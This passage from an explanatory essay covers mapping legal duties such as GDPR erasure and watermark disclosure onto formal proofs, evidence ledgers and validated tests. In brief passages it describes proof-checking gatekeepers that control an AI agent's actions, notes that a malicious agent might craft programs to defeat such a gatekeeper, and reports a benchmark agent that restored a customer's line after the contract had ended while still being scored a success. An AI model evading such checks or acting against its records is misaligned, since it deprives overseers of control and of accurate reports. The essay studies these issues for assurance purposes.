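With ε = 0.1, one inspection succeeds about 10% of the time and ten inspections succeed 63% of the time. A company that is caught pays a fine and must unlearn the data again to a set standard.

If there are no inspections, the company ignores the requests completely, however large the fine. Inspections change this, but each additional one has less effect. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, one inspection costs 1 unit and the set standard is ε = 0.1. With a fine of 20 units and requests covering 2% of the training data, their formula gives these choices:

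| Inspections | ε that the company chooses |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.06 |

Raising the fine also has less and less effect, because each further reduction in ε lowers accuracy by more than the last. In practice, fines are rare. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to one.

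Two of their results are less intuitive. When deletion requests and fines are both high, the regulator may do best to inspect less as requests increase, because companies respond to more requests by unlearning less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to detect. The regulator also always does better by its own measure if it announces the number of inspections in advance, but that measure counts income from fines as well as deletion. If the regulator cares enough about the money, it announces fewer inspections than it would have carried out in secret, and companies delete less thoroughly, which may leave Alice worse off.

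The model is more useful for these general patterns than for its numbers. It assumes that the regulator has the best possible test and that repeated tests make independent errors. The accuracy losses come from a theoretical bound, which Lin and colleagues checked on a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters. The model also doesn't determine which ε is lawful. With four inspections, a company that chooses ε = 0.1 meets the standard the regulator would impose on a violator but still has a 33% chance of a fine.

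### Three claims a developer might make

A company that uses certified removal with ε = 0.1 when customers ask for erasure could claim that the method helps it comply, is evidence that it complies, or is enough to comply.

To say that the method helps, the company needs a valid proof about the system it runs and a reason to think the method reduces a real harm without causing a worse one. A certified X-ray classifier that resists rare attacks but misses disease in five more patients might not meet the second requirement. The company should state its ε, but it doesn't have to show that the law would accept that value.

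If the company offers the method as evidence of compliance, it has to say which part of the law the method is relevant to and why 0.1 is low enough for that part. That figure has to be low enough for Alice, who bears the risk, and not just one the company can afford. The company also needs evidence that the world assumptions hold, for example that it found all her records, and separate evidence about back-ups and recipients. Others must be able to challenge all of this, as an applicant can challenge an employer even when its ratio is above four-fifths.

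A company can claim that using the method amounts to compliance only if a rule adopts the measure as the test, or if the company can show that the proof, together with true assumptions, satisfies every part of the duty. Article 17 doesn't adopt ε as a test, though Local Law 144 comes close to adopting the ratio as one. An employer that commissions the audit, publishes the summary and notifies candidates has complied with the city's law even if the ratio is 0.3. But a rejected applicant could use the same ratio as evidence against the employer under Title VII.

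## What would a faithful mapping from requirement to proof take?

Because Article 17 of the GDPR specifies no formal test, a company that wants to answer an erasure request with a proof has to connect the two itself. No regulator has laid down a procedure for this. The one below is a synthesis of ideas from law, safety engineering, measurement and computer security, and nobody has tried it out as a whole:

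1. Name the legal provision, who owes the duty and whom it protects.
2. Collect cases that the formal definition must accept and cases that it must reject.
3. State whether the proved property is necessary for compliance, sufficient or neither.
4. List the world assumptions and who answers for each.
5. Have an accountable body set the thresholds.
6. Check the running system as well as its design.
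7. Record what remains unproved and when to look again.

Suppose a phone company uses a simple model to predict which customers will cancel their contracts. Alice, a former customer, asks the company to erase her data. The company uses certified removal, which is practical for a model this simple, and proves that ε is at most 0.1 and δ is zero.

### The duty and the test cases

Alice relies on Article 17(1), on the ground that the company no longer needs her data. Tax law may require it to keep her invoices, but that exception doesn't cover the model. As controller, the phone company must erase the data even if it bought the removal software from someone else.

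Article 17 protects Alice, but the company should also ask whom the remedy could harm. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren et al., 2026) describes an experiment with membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Researchers deleted the 10% of records most exposed to the attack and retrained the model from scratch. Other records that had previously been safe were then exposed.

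The test cases should be ones that people can agree on even if they disagree about the law, like the empty release and the full copy for anonymity rules. Three are useful here:

- **The company deletes the whole model.** This certainly removes Alice from it, so a definition of erasure should accept it. Certified removal rejects it, because anyone can tell a missing model from a retrained one.
- **The model still depends heavily on Alice's record.** A definition should reject this. But suppose that erasing her would shift a parameter by 50 times the scale of the noise used in training, and the company leaves the parameter alone. The unchanged model satisfies the definition with ε = 50, so the definition needs a limit on ε.
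- **Bob's account lists Alice's name and number as a contact, and the company erases only her own account.** A definition should reject this too, but certified removal accepts it if the company has defined Alice's data as her account.

Certified removal is not necessary for erasure, since deleting the model would also erase Alice from it. It is not sufficient for compliance with Article 17 either, because the company also has to deal with back-ups, notify recipients and reply to Alice. If the company limits ε and includes Bob's entry, it can make the narrower claim that the method is sufficient to erase Alice from this model.

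### Who decides whether a definition fits the law?

Even the narrower claim depends on a judgement that the formal definition captures what Article 17 means by erasure. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates this judgement from the question of whether a program checks the definition correctly. A proof can sometimes show that it does. But if the rule is in natural language, Tan argues that no computation can decide whether the definition fits it, so a person with the authority to decide must do so. The gap between rule and definition may disappear if the rule is already formal, such as a required data format.

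That person needs evidence. Tan suggests tracing each clause of the rule to a part of the definition, trying test cases, and having someone else derive the definition independently. These checks can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a miscopied threshold or a missing convention about the load at which a stress limit applies. Tan also labels each piece of evidence as a mathematical proof, data, an authorised decision or an engineering argument, so that nobody mistakes an authorised decision for a mathematical proof.

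Tan tried the approach on part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program describing the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but for some there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so an engineer had to judge them. Likewise, if an unlearning test finds no trace of Alice but nobody knows how sensitive the test is, a person should judge the result instead of letting it pass automatically.

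Dividing the work between a formal definition and human reviewers creates another risk. If a company tells its reviewers to check only what the definition leaves out, part of the rule may go unchecked because each side thinks the other has covered it. Engineers and lawyers could both miss Bob's entry if the engineers assume that the lawyers have identified all of Alice's data and the lawyers assume that the software has.

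A definition can be wrong even if a human approves it. Tan cites research showing that experts, like everyone else, can rely too much on automated advice. The phone company's lawyer also has an interest in approving the cheaper method, and a regulator or court may disagree.

### Who answers for the assumptions?

Ciliberto and colleagues propose proof-carrying contracts, which offer a way to get from a proof about records to a claim about the world. In their travel example, a separate program works out what the agency's AI agent has to prove before each action, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the agent, as long as it has no other way to act.

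This guarantees only that the contract's records comply. Suppose the family set a budget of €2,000 and the records show €1,900. The hotel may have charged another €200 in fees. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two conditions:

- *Fidelity* means that the records remain a valid description of the world while the agent works. Here, the actual charges must never exceed the recorded amounts.
- *Adequacy* means that if the records comply and describe the world correctly, the world is safe in the sense the parties have specified. If the charges never exceed the recorded amounts, and those never exceed €2,000, the family can't pay more than €2,000.

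Simple arithmetic proves adequacy in this case, but it can't prove that a spending limit is the protection the family wanted. Fidelity depends on what others do. For example, the hotel has to honour its price, and the payment service has to refuse instructions that bypass the checking program.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording how the parties deal with each condition of this kind. They may prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. Accepting a risk makes sense in a contract, because the people who bear it have agreed to it. Alice has signed nothing, so the phone company can't accept for her the risk that her data survives in a back-up. It can leave that risk in place only if the law allows it.

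### Who sets the thresholds?

With ε = 0.1, an observer who starts out 50% sure that Alice's data was once in the model can become at most about 52.5% sure. Brännvall and colleagues report that the US standards institute NIST associates this ε with strong protection, but they know of no data protection authority that has set a limit. They also stress that no measurement can determine how small a risk to one person must be to count as insignificant. The phone company shouldn't decide this alone, because a higher ε saves it money and Alice bears the risk.

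Brännvall and colleagues ask whether companies could agree on tests and thresholds with an authority in advance, in a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests a system under the authority's supervision. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox for AI by August 2027. Fixing the thresholds first prevents a company from choosing them to suit its results. Agreeing on the tests also makes it harder for a provider to look good by leaving some out, a conflict of interest that Brännvall and colleagues take from earlier work. However, the authority then shares responsibility for the tests it chooses.

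Until a regulator sets a figure, the phone company can only propose 0.1, give its reasons and let Alice or the regulator contest them.

### Testing the test

The proof covers a removal procedure, but the company may have made a mistake in running it. Somebody should therefore test the actual model, for example with membership inference. If the test finds nothing, either Alice's data is gone or the test was too weak to detect it.

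Brännvall and colleagues want people to validate such tests as they would a measuring instrument. The tester should state the smallest leak that the test reliably detects, whether it tends to report too much or too little, and how uncertain the result is. Their example is a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. The tester applies it to 1,000 records that a model was trained on:

1. If the model leaks nothing, the test still flags one record on average.
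2. Chance alone produces three or more flags 8% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the tester needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.
3. To have a 95% chance of getting four flags, about seven in every thousand records must be leaking. This assumes that the attack catches every leaking record. If it catches only one in ten, about 68 must be leaking.

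A test could therefore find no leakage even if it had little chance of detecting several exposed people. If it flags exactly one record, as chance predicts, the best estimate of the number leaking is zero, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.7 records in the thousand, again assuming a perfect attack. A cautious regulator would compare the threshold with that upper limit rather than with the best estimate.

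The tester can measure a test's sensitivity by creating leaks on purpose. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets, copied a known share of real records into a dataset and checked whether the reported risk rose with that share. It usually did, but on two datasets the risk reported by one of the tool's three attacks did not track the share. The phone company could similarly add invented customers to its training data, request the erasure of some through the form that Alice used, and check whether the test still finds them. This would also show whether the staff and software find all the records they should.

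The company would still learn little about Alice from the result. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which an attack identified 4% of all records but found the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. A direct test for Alice needs her record, which the company has to erase. It could run the test just before deleting the record, within the time Article 17 allows, but nobody could repeat it afterwards. The company should therefore keep a report that describes the test, its detection limit and the results for the most exposed records.

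### An erasure ledger

Evidence of different strengths is easy to confuse once it is in the same file. Huang's *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that classifies each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Huang examined 456 recorded benchmark runs in which AI agents handled telephone-company customers. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 as failures, and three further checks raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark had scored as a success, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Huang does not count the remaining 49 runs as compliant, because the checks may have missed something.

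A ledger for Alice's request might look like this:

| What must be true | Who answers for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The proof of ε ≤ 0.1 is correct | The engineers | Established, for the data that the company selected |
| The company selected all of Alice's data | The privacy team | Addressed: it found Bob's entry, but call notes may contain more |
| An ε of 0.1 is low enough | The regulator | Addressed: the company gave reasons, but nobody has ruled on them |
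| The software did what the proof describes | The engineers | Addressed: the test no longer finds the invented customers |
| No back-up restores her data | The IT department | Addressed: staff overwrite back-ups after 30 days |
| Recipients know about the erasure | The privacy team | Established: it has notified all of them |
| Other customers are no more exposed than before | Nobody yet | Unaddressed |
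| Alice received an answer within a month | Customer service | Established |

The company remains legally responsible for every row, whoever answers for it internally.

The ledger also needs to list what would trigger a new review. If each removal can add 0.01 to ε, the company must retrain the model before the eleventh removal. It should also review the case again if somebody publishes a stronger attack, if the EDPB changes its position, or if Alice's name turns up in another database. If the formal definition changes, Tan would give it a new version number and recheck everything that relied on the old definition.

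### A certificate for a watermark

Delbianco and colleagues have worked out much of this procedure for text watermarks. Before release, the provider would publish a certificate that names the exact versions of the model, detector and secret key. It would list the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing tested, the error rates, and the cases in which the detector should not be used for a verdict. This certificate would not be an official EU certificate of conformity.

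Each time somebody checked a text, the detector would issue a signed report. The report would identify the text and the certificate, show whether the text falls within the tested range, and give a verdict of "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". Delbianco and colleagues would forbid a provider to present the score as the probability that AI wrote the text. After any significant change to the model or detector, the provider would have to recalibrate the detector on texts of known origin.

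The certificate has to state how much editing the calibration allowed for. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set the detector to wrongly answer "not supported" for 10% of watermarked texts. When they calibrated it on unedited texts and then replaced 15% of the tokens in new texts, the error rate rose to between 80% and 99.8%. Calibrating on edited texts brought the rate back to about 10%, but the detector then answered "inconclusive" more often.

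The detector also worked better on longer texts. With 10% of the tokens replaced, it recognised 24% of the watermarked texts of 200 tokens and found about two-thirds inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens it recognised 90%. A provider could make its detector look reliable by certifying only long texts, so a regulator should check what the certificate excludes. Delbianco and colleagues also see a disincentive to improve detectors. The EU's Code lets providers restrict access to unreliable text detectors, so a provider that improves its detector may lose some control over who uses it.

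The table applies the seven steps to a watermark and to a certified X-ray classifier.

| Step | Certified X-ray classifier | Watermarked chatbot text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The provider owes it under Article 15, mainly to patients | The provider owes it under Article 50(2), to people who see the text |
| Test case | Must reject a program that calls every X-ray healthy | Must reject a detector that flags every text |
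| Necessary or sufficient? | Neither | Neither |
| An important assumption | Attackers can make only small changes; the hospital's security staff answer for this | New texts resemble the calibration texts; the provider answers for this |
| Thresholds | A standards body or regulator sets the radius and the acceptable rate of missed cases | A regulator sets a limit for each kind of error |
| Running system | A trial on the hospital's own machines | Tests of the deployed detector on edited texts |
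| Unproved | That the diagnosis is right | Who wrote the text, and whether it is true |
| Look again | When the patients or machines change | When the model, detector or key changes |

### No finite rulebook certifies every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for some simple requirements, a developer cannot follow these steps once and end up with a complete set of rules that a machine can apply to every future case. In the paper, an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The programs must never perform a certain forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every approval in finite time.

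Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it ends. A rulebook that approved every safe program and no unsafe one could therefore be used to identify every computation that never ends. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can do this.

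The gatekeeper can still confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. It cannot confirm every violation of two other rules by running the program. One requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and the other requires it to answer every request eventually.

The theorem depends on three assumptions. The programming language must be able to express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. The rule must concern what a program visibly does, not how its code is written. Every approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check. An X-ray classifier does limited computation on each image, so the theorem does not apply to it. If programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can always reach the right answer by running the program until that limit, but no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program.

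The theorem also concerns a gatekeeper that has to approve every safe program, whereas a developer usually needs to certify only its own. A gatekeeper can approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Some operating systems already do this with programs that extend their core, although they reject some safe ones as a result. In Pérez-Acle's tests on 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught all of those. Difficult cases were rare unless somebody designed them to defeat the gatekeeper, which a malicious agent might do.

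### Duties written for easy proof

If people want a duty that evidence can confirm, Pérez-Acle advises them to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. A short record shows that the program published the statement, and nothing the program does later can undo this. A duty never to do something can't be confirmed this way, because no finite record can show that the program will never do it.

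For erasure, this advice might mean replacing "erase Alice's data" with "delete the listed records and publish a signed receipt". The receipt would be just as valid if the list left out Bob's entry, so a company could prove that it had complied without serving the purpose for which lawmakers created the duty. New York's Local Law 144 already works somewhat like this, since an employer can satisfy it by publishing a very poor ratio.

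*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related choice between ordinary and formal language for writing laws that software will apply. Its example is an EU rule on lorry drivers' hours, which a device in the vehicle called a tachograph helps to enforce. Ordinary language leaves programmers to settle ambiguities, so different programs may apply the same law differently. Even "driving time", which the regulation defines, causes difficulties, and such calculations have led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. A formal rule would remove the ambiguity, but most drivers couldn't read it, and it might not give them the reasons for a decision. The paper recommends neither option.

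Greater precision would not make the tachograph measure tiredness, either. A driver who slept badly may be dangerous after three hours, well within the limit. Like a speed limit, the limit on hours is useful but would be a poor replacement for the duty to drive safely. Lawmakers can keep both kinds of duty. They could require a signed deletion record for every erasure request and leave Article 17 as it is. The record would then help a regulator investigate, but it would not settle whether the company erased the data. Companies would have less certainty than under a purely formal rule, but Alice could still complain if her number turned up in Bob's account.
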